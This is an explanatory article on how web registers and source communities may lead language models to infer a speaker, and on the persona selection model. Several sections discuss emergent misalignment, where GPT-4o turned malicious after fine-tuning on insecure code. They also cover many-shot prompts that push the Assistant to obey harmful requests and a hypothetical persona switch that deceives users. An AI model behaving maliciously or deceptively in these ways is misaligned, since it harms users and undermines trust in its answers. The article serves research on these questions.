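# What source community and web genre teach a language model about who is speaking

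## What register, genre and source community are, and how a model meets them

A large language model learns most of what it knows about language from web pages. People write those pages in settings with their own habits of language, such as course sites, help forums, newsrooms and shops. Linguists call the varieties of language that go with such settings registers, and they studied them long before language models existed. Registers now interest AI researchers too, because a model that learns to predict text from all these settings might also learn to infer what kind of person is writing, or it might learn only what each kind of text looks like. If it does learn to infer the writer, turning it into a chat assistant might amount to choosing one kind of person.

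Take a single question: why does a login form fail when somebody types an apostrophe into the name box? Here are four invented answers.

- From a textbook: "If a program assembles a database query by joining strings, a quotation mark in the input ends the string early, and the database treats the remainder as code. Section 6 introduces parameterised queries, which remove the problem."
- From a Q&A site: "You're pasting the name straight into the query, so the apostrophe closes the string. Use a prepared statement, example below. Don't escape it by hand like the other answer tells you to."
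- From a forum thread: "haha we had this for YEARS, found out when a Mrs O'Neill couldn't order curtains. think my nephew fixed it with some plugin?? will ask him sunday"
- From a CTF write-up, a participant's account of solving a challenge in a capture-the-flag security contest: "A lone apostrophe in the username field gave us a server error, which smelled like injection. Twenty minutes later we were admin and the flag was sitting in the notes table."

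The topic is nearly the same each time, but a reader learns a good deal about each writer. The textbook author knows the material, has no idea who is reading, and expects them to carry on to Section 6. Whoever wrote the Q&A answer has looked at one stranger's code and is competing with another answer. The forum poster sells curtains, or helps someone who does, and isn't a programmer. The contest player broke in on purpose, with a team, and enjoyed it; the reader can tell only from the word "flag" that the server's owner had invited the attack. A reader could also guess how each of them would behave on other questions, and so whose tax advice to trust. The subject matters for AI safety because of this inference from voice to conduct.

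### Register, genre, topic and community

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation, including people's purposes in it. Describing a register means describing the situation, counting the words and structures that are common in it, and explaining why the situation calls for them. In face-to-face conversation, two people share a time and place and talk about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions are frequent. All of these are rare in news reports, because the reporter addresses nobody in particular. Registers differ mainly in how often they use each word or construction, since very few have any that occur nowhere else.

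Registers can differ greatly in how often they use a feature. Biber (2012), in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, took 1,000 clauses like "I thought (that) you did it" from each of three registers and counted how often "that" was left out. It was missing from 86% of the clauses in conversation, 27% in newspapers and 6% in academic prose. Even the ordinary verb "have" tends to take different objects, such as "lunch", "fun", "kids" or "no idea" in conversation and "an effect" or "implications" in informational writing. Biber concludes that a description of average English describes no register accurately.

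Biber and Conrad treat genre as a different way of looking at a text, one that focuses on the conventions that structure a complete document, such as the way a letter opens. These conventions may appear only once in a text. People who build text classifiers are less strict about the distinction. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* that such work often uses "register" and "genre" interchangeably. The *Genre Annotation Guidelines (GINCO)*, written for labelling web pages, define a genre as "essentially a document type based on purpose", which is close to what Biber means by a register. The distinction is still worth keeping. A CTF write-up is a genre, a recognised type of document. Its register is the variety of language in it, which it may share with other technical accounts written after the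 event.

Topic is also distinct from register. Henriksson and colleagues give the example of a Swedish page about scrambled eggs, which begins with the author eating them before going out to pick berries, then turns into a list of ingredients and steps. The register changes while the topic and author stay the same. Across the web as a whole, topic and format are nearly independent. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a crawl of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats such as tutorial, news article and Q&A forum. The normalised mutual information between the two labels was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means that knowing one label doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that each label determines the other. When an algorithm grouped the same pages by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of a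 text), the groups matched topic far more closely than format, 0.46 against 0.13. An embedding can therefore capture a page's topic much better than its format. This result comes from one small embedding model and may not hold for a large model that writes text.

A source community is the group of people, usually gathered at a site, in which a text was written. Biber and Conrad use "dialect" for varieties that belong to groups of speakers. A source community has features of both dialect and register, because its members share a situation and often also a trade, a set of jokes and a view of outsiders. A forum for nurses and a forum for day traders may share a register, but they are different communities. Provenance is the record of a document's site, author, date and purpose. There are too many sites to treat each one as a category. In Wettig and colleagues' crawl, about 18,500 web domains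 supplied more than a thousand documents each, and another 14.7 million supplied fewer.

### What a web crawl contains

The most developed scheme for labelling web registers is based on the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which was designed to cover the whole open web instead of a hand-picked list of page types. Henriksson and colleagues use a version with 9 main registers and 16 subregisters, 25 classes in all. Narrative, for instance, divides into news report, sports report and narrative blog. A page gets only a main label if it fits no subregister, and can get several labels if it mixes registers.

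*Web register annotation guidelines*, from TurkuNLP, the Finnish research group behind this version of the scheme, gives annotators a series of questions. They first check whether the page is machine-translated, a song or poem, originally spoken, or a written discussion among several participants. If none of these applies, they decide whether its purpose is to narrate events, instruct, inform, give an opinion, or persuade and sell. The scheme only partly separates the four answers about the apostrophe. The forum thread and the Q&A page both count as interactive discussion, while course material counts as informational description. The CTF write-up has no class of its own and would probably be labelled a narrative blog or a how-to, depending on the annotator. Wettig and colleagues separate Q&A forums from other discussion, but they merged forums with comment sections because the model doing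 the labelling could not reliably distinguish them.

In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) ran Henriksson and colleagues' classifier over a very large crawl. The table compares the shares they found in the crawl's English part with those that Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021) reported in *Beyond the English Web* for the much smaller, hand-labelled English CORE.

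| Main register | Typical pages | HPLT crawl, English | CORE, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | encyclopedias, research articles, FAQs | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Narrative | news, sports reports, personal blogs | 18.1% | 36.5% |
| Informational persuasion | product pages, editorials | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Interactive discussion | forums, Q&A sites | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Opinion | reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 5.4% | 16.2% |
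| Machine-translated | any | 3.3% | not used |
| How-to or instructions | recipes, guides | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Lyrical | songs, poems | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Spoken | interviews, speeches | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Several labels | for example, story and recipe | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| No label | | 2.5% | 1.2% |

These figures are rough. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, averages 77% on the languages it trained on. People find the task hard too. Henriksson and colleagues cite a figure for the English CORE, where at least three of four annotators agreed on 69% of texts. The two columns also come from different samples of the web. CORE's makers found pages through Google searches, which return fewer shops and legal notices than a crawler does. Burchell and colleagues set their extraction tool to drop reader comments, so their discussion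 share largely leaves out talk underneath articles.

Cleaning also changes the mix of registers a model is trained on. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, examined the register labels across the many languages of the next release and found that news reports were now the most common subregister overall, whereas narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles had led before. They attribute the change to stricter removal of near-duplicate pages.

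Small shares still amount to a lot of text. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 314 billion tokens of English interactive discussion in a less heavily cleaned version of the HPLT crawl shown in the table. That is enough for a model to become very familiar with how forum posters talk.

### From web pages to the Assistant

A model reads this material during pretraining. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in roughly that document's style. Normally the model gets no label for the kind of text it is reading. Repo and colleagues point out that web-crawled training sets carry no register information. Burchell and colleagues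 store each page's address and date with its text, but a standard training run uses only the text.

Recognising the register nevertheless helps a model predict text, and Biber's counts let us estimate how much it helps in one case. Suppose a predictor meets his three registers equally often and must guess, at each clause, whether "that" will appear. If it ignores register, it does best by using the pooled rate of about 60% for "that", which is wrong for all three registers. The remaining uncertainty is 0.97 bits per clause, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. If it knows the register, the average falls to 0.58 bits. Pretraining rewards such reductions in uncertainty, for this word and for thousands of other choices, so a model should come to track register in some form. The calculation does not show that it must track anything about the person.

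Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. To make a chat model, developers fine-tune on conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers separating a system message that gives context, the user's message, and the reply. The model learns to write the replies of a character called the Assistant. Later training usually rewards replies that people or other models rate highly. A persona is any character with traits and habits that a model can write as. A base model can write as many personas, and the chat layout normally leads a chat model to write as the Assistant.

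A chat model can still take on other registers when asked, though not perfectly. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) described a situation to seven chat models, in one case with a system message telling the model it was a participant in a creative-writing forum. They compared the output with human writing from the same kind of setting on 67 grammatical and lexical features proposed by Biber. The models' text differed from the human text in all five registers tested, and larger models were not consistently closer. The researchers left out base models because these tend not to follow instructions, so the gap could come from assistant training or predate it.

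### Looking inside a model, and scoring what it writes

Researchers often look for registers and personas inside a model with a sparse autoencoder. At each layer the model represents every token as a list of numbers, $x$, usually thousands of entries long, and single entries seldom mean anything a person can name. So researchers run the model over a large amount of text, store the lists from one layer, and train a small second network to rebuild each $x$ from a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero:

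$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c, \qquad \text{minimise } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the quantity to minimise penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of $f$ has its own direction in the model's activity, a column of $D$, and that direction is a feature. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the passages on which its entry is largest. The name can be wrong, because a feature that is strongly active on forum posts might represent lower-case typing, the layout of a thread, or a certain sort of amateur, and the top passages can look much the same in each case.

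Steering tests how a direction affects what a model writes. While the model generates text, researchers replace $x$ at some layer with $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and compare the result with the model's unmodified output. The direction may be a sparse autoencoder feature or the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of texts, such as textbook pages and forum pages. If adding it makes the answers sloppier in substance as well as chattier in tone, the direction has a causal effect on both. A large enough $\alpha$ will ruin the text whatever the direction represents, so careful researchers try several strengths and also test random directions for comparison.

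Another tool scores a model's answers. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. To measure it, researchers ask the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to that data, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sample many answers to each. A second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. In a common version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish and stray code. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that count as misaligned, so 40 out of 800 is 5%. Some studies divide by the coherent answers only, which gives a higher rate for a model that often produces incoherent ones. The judge scores only the text and may give a crude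 forum voice a lower score for its crudeness, which is a problem when studying voice.

### Who is speaking, or what such text looks like

A speaker variable is an unobserved quantity that represents who is writing, which a model could infer from the text so far and use to predict the rest. It is hard to tell from ordinary web pages whether models have anything like one, because how people write there usually matches who they are. Most people who write like the curtain seller are amateurs, so a model that has learned only what amateur posts look like will predict their spelling and bad advice about as well as a model that has learned what amateurs are like.

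Separating a writer's style from their conduct can help show whether a model has learned what a kind of text looks like or what kind of person writes it. For example, a developer could fine-tune a model on careless security advice in faultless textbook prose, then ask it for a chatty note about medicines. The carelessness should stay mostly in textbook prose about security if the model has learned what that kind of text looks like, but it should carry over to the note if the model has learned about a careless person. Mixed results are possible, and perhaps likely, since a model could track the writer's expertise in some communities and little more than punctuation in others.

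## The view that a model infers an author and fine-tuning selects one

Many researchers think a language model learns what kind of person writes each kind of text, because inferring who is writing helps it predict the next word. On this view, a base model uses the text so far to work out which of many speakers it is continuing, and fine-tuning makes the Assistant its default. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that models infer authors' beliefs and goals. The same year, *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguished the model from the characters it produces. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave the fullest account of what fine-tuning adds, without claiming that the idea was original.

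### The prediction as a mixture

The view has a compact mathematical form. Let $s$ stand for a possible speaker. Then

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{s} p(\text{next} \mid s, \text{text})\; p(s \mid \text{text})$$

The last factor is the probability that speaker $s$ is writing, given the text so far. The factor before it is the probability that this speaker would continue the text in a particular way. The model's prediction is the average over speakers, weighted by how likely each one is. By Bayes' rule, the weight $p(s \mid \text{text})$ is proportional to $p(s)\,p(\text{text} \mid s)$, where $p(s)$ is the speaker's share before any text appears and $p(\text{text} \mid s)$ is the chance that this speaker would write that text.

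In a hypothetical example, a model is continuing a page about a login form that breaks on apostrophes. The writer could be a textbook author, someone answering on a Q&A site, or a contest player writing up a challenge. Then the text includes a phrase from hacking contests, such as "and there was our flag".

| Speaker | Share before the phrase | Chance of writing the phrase | Share after the phrase | Chance of giving a solution without a caveat |
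|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook author | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Q&A answerer | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 20% |
| CTF write-up author | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 90% |

Multiplying each old share by the chance of the phrase gives 0.0005, 0.0009 and 0.0100, which total 0.0114. Dividing each product by that total gives the new shares, and the write-up's share rises from 5% to about 88%. The chance of a solution without a caveat rises from about 19% (0.50 × 10% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.05 × 90%) to about 81%. Although the phrase had nothing to do with caveats, it changed the prediction because, in this invented world, people who write that way also tend to leave caveats out.

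*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula, with a "concept" in place of the speaker, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given the examples that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on lists like that. Xie and colleagues argue that pretraining contains many short biographies, in which a nationality tends to follow a name. To predict those pages well, a model has to infer that the text is a biography, and the same inference works on the list.

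In their model of the data, each document begins with a random draw of a concept $\theta$, which then governs which words tend to follow which. After $n$ examples in a prompt, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one, $\theta^*$, changes by a factor of

$$e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

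If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. Only the right concept remains, and Xie and colleagues call it "selected", although nothing in the model makes a choice. They prove that this happens when the right concept differs from its rivals by more than the disturbance caused by stringing unrelated examples together, something ordinary documents seldom do.

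The proof assumes a model that fits its pretraining data exactly, and no real model does. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data with this structure. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and the concept structure was crucial to that ability. Larger networks learned better from the prompt even when they predicted the training data no better than smaller ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

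In this sum, $s$ doesn't have to be a person. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes out the same sum and notes that the hidden variable could be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a regression problem. The sum also doesn't describe a mechanism. *R$^2$A* (2026), which applies it to personas, calls it a functional decomposition that doesn't need separate modules for choosing a persona and for acting it out. Any distribution over text can be written as a mixture, even if that means inventing a new speaker for every document. The view is therefore testable only if it also claims that there are far fewer speakers than documents, and that each speaker ties together traits that show up in different places, such as slang on one page and recklessness on another.

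### Models of authors

Andreas claims that real models, when predicting text, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. He also claims that these representations affect what the models write, much as a person's intentions affect what they write. He adds that this doesn't make models human-like in general.

His argument starts with a person who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes a sentence. The model is given only the sentence. But suppose a text begins by presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to infer what else someone with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

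To show that the idea can work, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed, with no byline. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, then had it generate new ones. About 31% of the new articles fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third, so the network had not blended the authors into one average writer. A simple classifier reading the network's internal activity halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state on articles by the first type, it generated statements of that type 89% of the time.

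The experiment shows that a network can learn to track who is writing from prediction alone. It can't show whether the network has learned about people or about text, because the toy authors have no traits apart from the statements they list, and a running record of which statements have appeared would identify the author just as well.

Andreas takes a more natural case, product reviews, from 2017 work by Radford and colleagues. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted whether the withheld rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The hidden variable here is an attitude, and it has a causal effect on the text. But an attitude to a product lasts for one review,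 and the view that a model infers an author depends on something more durable, closer to a character.

Models can also recognize individual writers. In a comment reproduced in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus reports giving the base version of GPT-4 the text of two forum comments and having it predict who wrote them. It assigned a probability of about 92% to the correct name for one and 6% for the other. The comment it identified more confidently was by gwern, who had posted more than 11,000 comments on that forum, according to another user. The result is consistent with the model having learned a lot about some writers, but a model could predict a writer's name without having learned about their character.

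### The simulator and its characters

*Simulators* argues that asking what a language model wants confuses the model with the characters it can write. In the essay's terms, the trained network is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, and simulacra are the characters that appear when the rule runs. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a rock and two people pursuing opposite goals without sharing either person's goal.

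Training by prediction rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, whoever wrote the text. This is the basis for janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. Training therefore doesn't push a more capable model to make its characters more capable. The model should get better at predicting the curtain seller's wrong guess about a plugin, just as it gets better at predicting a textbook.

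The essay is about models trained only to predict text, and its claims are conditional on training having produced a predictor. It leaves open what happens when a developer then trains the model on its answers.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah formally state it, has four parts. First, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes guesses about what the Assistant is like, such as whether it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, post-training, their term for all training after pretraining, works like evidence about the Assistant. When a developer trains on a reply $y$ to a request $x$, guesses under which the Assistant would have said $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. Third, the result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. Fourth, one can predict what an AI assistant will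 do by asking what the Assistant would do, according to the model's idea of that character.

On this view, we can predict the side effects of training a model on an answer by asking what sort of person would have given it. Marks and colleagues use this rule to explain why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general, why training on archaic bird names can make it answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and why a prompt that asks for the insecure code removes most of the harm.

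The rule also covers traits that nobody trained. The essay *llms roleplay characters* points out that Anthropic, Claude's developer, aimed for an ethical, curious and kind character and never told it to have a favourite film. Claude still tends to name *The Godfather*. On the essay's reading, the base model filled in the other traits of the sort of person who has the ones Anthropic trained.

Marks and colleagues list five things they are not claiming:

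- They don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does.
- Post-training can teach new abilities. No persona in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.
- The Assistant need not be one coherent character. Some attacks fill a prompt with examples in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests, and these act as evidence that it obeys everything.
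- A model doesn't always stay in character. After a request to repeat one word many times, for instance, it may start to produce text that resembles its pretraining data.
- The performance can be poor. When a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues blame its limited ability to play a competent character.

The allowance for poor performances makes the view harder to refute. Marks and colleagues compare a strange answer to a line in a story where a character says water boils at 50°C. The writer may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known the boiling point. They count the line against their view only if it served some other purpose, such as a coded message. This distinction is reasonable, but an outsider who sees only the line often can't draw it.

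They also give three reasons to expect training to reuse personas rather than build something new. First, a base model can already write as many agents with many goals, so it has the machinery for goal-directed behaviour. Second, developers reward answers that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give. Third, they argue, training tends to adapt what is already there, as evolution turned one ancestral forelimb into wings and flippers. The second reason would be weaker if a developer rewarded outputs that no person would produce, such as control signals for hundreds of factories.

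### Fine-tuning as many small updates

The invented example can show how training a model on one trait could also teach it another. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on security answers that leave out the caveat and, for simplicity, that the missing caveats are the only evidence about who is writing. Each answer multiplies the textbook author's share by 0.1, the Q&A answerer's by 0.2 and the write-up author's by 0.9, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. The write-up author's share rises from 5% to about 24% after one answer, 64% after two and 90% after three. Over those three answers, the chance that the model uses the contest phrase rises from about 1% to 18%, although none of them contained it.

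When the phrase stood in a prompt, its effect ended with that document. Fine-tuning changes the shares with which every later document begins.

Real fine-tuning makes the training text more probable in small steps, by gradient descent. The result resembles Bayes' rule but isn't the same. To see why, imagine a model that really did store a share $\pi_s$ for each speaker, in the form of adjustable log-weights $a_s$, along with a separate predictor $p_s$ for what each speaker writes. For a training text $x$,

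$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial a_s} = r_s - \pi_s, \qquad r_s = \frac{\pi_s\, p_s(x)}{\sum_{t} \pi_t\, p_t(x)}$$

where $r_s$ is the share that Bayes' rule would give the speaker after seeing $x$. Gradient descent therefore favours the speakers that Bayes' rule favours. For the contest phrase, the gradient is +0.83 for the write-up author, −0.46 for the textbook author and −0.37 for the Q&A answerer. The size of the change is another matter. With a step size of 0.1, one step takes the write-up's share from 5% to 5.6%, whereas Bayes' rule takes it straight to 88%. Further steps on the same phrase keep pushing the share up, while a Bayesian reader learns nothing from reading a page twice.

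A more serious difference is that the same step also changes the predictors $p_s$. The model can make caveat-free answers more probable by assigning more probability to a contest player being the writer, or by learning that textbook authors leave out caveats too. The first change should also make contest slang and other habits of contest players more probable, but the second needn't. The training text is the same in both cases, and the formula doesn't determine which change is easier for a real network, where speakers and predictors depend on the same parameters.

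Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of the view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", which holds that a fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor, but with revised beliefs about who is writing. They judge this version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### A test with true and false answers

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested the view on truthfulness. The web doesn't label claims as true or false, yet researchers had found signs that models distinguish the two internally. Joshi and colleagues suggested that models learn the distinction by grouping sources. The BBC and the *New York Times* share a formal style and many beliefs, so a model could group them with other reliable sources into a truthful persona. It could then predict that a member of the group will also be right about a subject the model has never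 seen that member cover.

If so, a model should select a more truthful or less truthful speaker before it starts to answer. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each question, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that activity whether its answer would be true. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, which is above chance but far from reliable. The probe also beat chance within five of the six largest question categories, so topic can't be the whole explanation. Since the activity came from the question alone, Joshi and colleagues think it probably reflected the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

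They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, which were about unrelated facts. In a second run, they trained it on false answers. As a control, they trained it on the same number of ordinary trivia questions or search queries, which might improve its question answering in general. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
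|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Search queries (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Training the model on true answers to some questions made it more truthful on others, even when Joshi and colleagues left whole categories out of the training data. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four-fifths, which suggests that the model was drawing on something it already had. The last column is a tougher test because its questions come from a different collection. On those questions, training on true answers produced a gain of only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points either way, while training on false answers had a clear effect. So there is much better evidence that falsehood spreads beyond the original question set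 than that truthfulness does.

TruthfulQA also has a weakness, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model that had learned only to contradict the question would look more truthful on unrelated topics.

To test whether the grouping of sources matters, the researchers created a synthetic set of arithmetic equations. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same expression might equal 5 if the operator meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. Seven labelled agents produced the equations. Three of them used all four operators, while the other four used only three, which left the fourth for testing. In one version, two of the three agents that used every operator were nearly always truthful and the third was nearly always false. In the other version, each of these three was truthful about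 two operators and wrong about the other two, so no truthful group existed.

When the training data included a truthful group, the small network predicted that a new agent with a truthful record would also be right about the operator that agent had never used. Without the group, it predicted that the same agent would be wrong, because the most similar agent in training was wrong about that operator. Training included true answers for every operator in both versions, but the network could generalize truthfulness to a new case only if truthful agents resembled one another. This is the study's most direct support for the view, since the two versions differ only in how habits are combined within agents.

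Probes in the arithmetic world also showed that, just before answering, the network encoded both the true and the false answer and seemed to select one based on the agent. If large models work like this, fine-tuning for truthfulness might only have to change which answer they select.

But the arithmetic network was given each agent's name as a label, while a model trained on web text has to infer the source from the text itself. The agents had no style apart from their answers, and the truthful ones agreed about nearly everything, unlike real experts. Joshi and colleagues conclude that features grouping truthful sources exist, but they don't know what those features are, or whether they track truth or something that often accompanies it, such as formality.

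### Later evidence

Work from 2026 has mostly tested whether the components of a persona exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished chat model, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions are as easy to read from base models' activity as from tuned models'. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that measures how strongly a model is in its default Assistant mode, and Marks and colleagues note that base models have it too. These findings fit the selection view well, but we would also expect them if post-training reused old concepts in any way, whether or not it changed the speaker.

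*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) came closer to testing the inference itself. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, summarised 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries, either as the plain Assistant or in one of the roles, and judged whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave the librarian's summaries an 89% chance of being its own and the pirate's a 5% chance.

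For the more theatrical characters, these judgements followed how much more certain the model's word-by-word predictions were in character than as the Assistant. They did not depend mainly on a comparison with the actual writer. G. also tried the other characters as the baseline, and none worked as well across the theatrical roles. G. suggests that the model behaves as if it were running a likelihood-ratio test, comparing how well "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this" explain the text. Bayes' rule requires this calculation when there are two possible speakers. The evidence is correlational, and G. did not find circuits that would carry out such a test. Pirates and dragons also have very distinctive vocabularies, so the model could make these judgements by tracking voice alone.

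Some researchers now use this view to design pretraining data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes inserting short first-person reflections by a chosen character throughout the pretraining documents, each preceded by a marker that later introduces the assistant's replies. Post-training would then base the assistant on a character the developer had written, instead of on whatever mixture the web supplied.

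### How much it explains, according to its authors

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like a neutral operating system, and every goal it appears to pursue belongs to a character it is running. At the other end, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People who hold this second view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

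An intermediate possibility is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose a model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer well in general but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would deceive the user even though neither character lies, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

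Some of the evidence they report counts against the idea of the monster, a hidden agent with its own goals. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat layout, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a base model would, and showed no sign of such an agent.

Other evidence counts against the view that the model is a pure predictor. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message. The user promised to flip a coin, then ask for a dice calculation if it came up heads or a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the words "it came up" with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the two sides of the coin, it still favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model stayed near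 50%. Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicts when somebody other than the Assistant is speaking, which a change in the speakers' shares of the mixture would not do alone. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but also that the model itself may have acquired preferences.

Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, often connected with refusals or with questions about the model's emotions. In one study these made up less than 1% of the features. This small share seems to favour selection, but Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case current methods would overcount them. The studies they cite disagree on whether post-training teaches new skills. Models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their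 pretraining data, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained an ability their base versions lacked.

In a shorter statement, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the view captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it will continue to. A model learns its personas in pretraining, so longer and more intensive post-training could produce assistants that resemble those personas less. Marks and colleagues did not find that the view predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, though they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

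## Rival views: text statistics without an author, and weakened assistant training

Much of the case for the persona selection model rests on emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 exchanges in which the assistant's code contained security holes the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, as if training had favoured a saboteur. Two other explanations don't involve such a character. The model may have learned only which words, topics and formats occur together, so that training on insecure code also made the text that usually surrounds it more likely. Or fine-tuning may have damaged the earlier training that turned a text predictor into a polite assistant.

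### The company that insecure code keeps

A reader proposed the co-occurrence explanation in a comment on *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post about the experiment. The reader asked where insecure code, hacks and exploits would appear in a model's pretraining data, and guessed dark-web forums and threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where "evil stuff" would also be common.

If that guess is right, a page that contains insecure code is more likely than average to contain abuse as well, and a model that learns this link predicts such pages better. The model may store the link most efficiently by using some of the same internal features for insecure code and hostile talk. Fine-tuning on thousands of insecure programs then strengthens those features, and they remain strong when somebody asks the model what it would do as ruler of the world. This makes hostile answers more likely,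 even though the model has represented nothing about who is writing.

The explanation can hold even if most insecure code comes from people in a hurry, few of them criminals, because it only requires hostile talk to be more common near insecure code than elsewhere. Suppose that hostile talk appears on one in 1,000 ordinary pages and one in 100 pages with insecure code. Then 99% of the pages with insecure code are harmless, but a model that moved from the first rate to the second would turn hostile ten times as often. Misaligned answers are often similarly rare. The comment gave no counts of what surrounds insecure code on the web, so the size of the difference is a guess.

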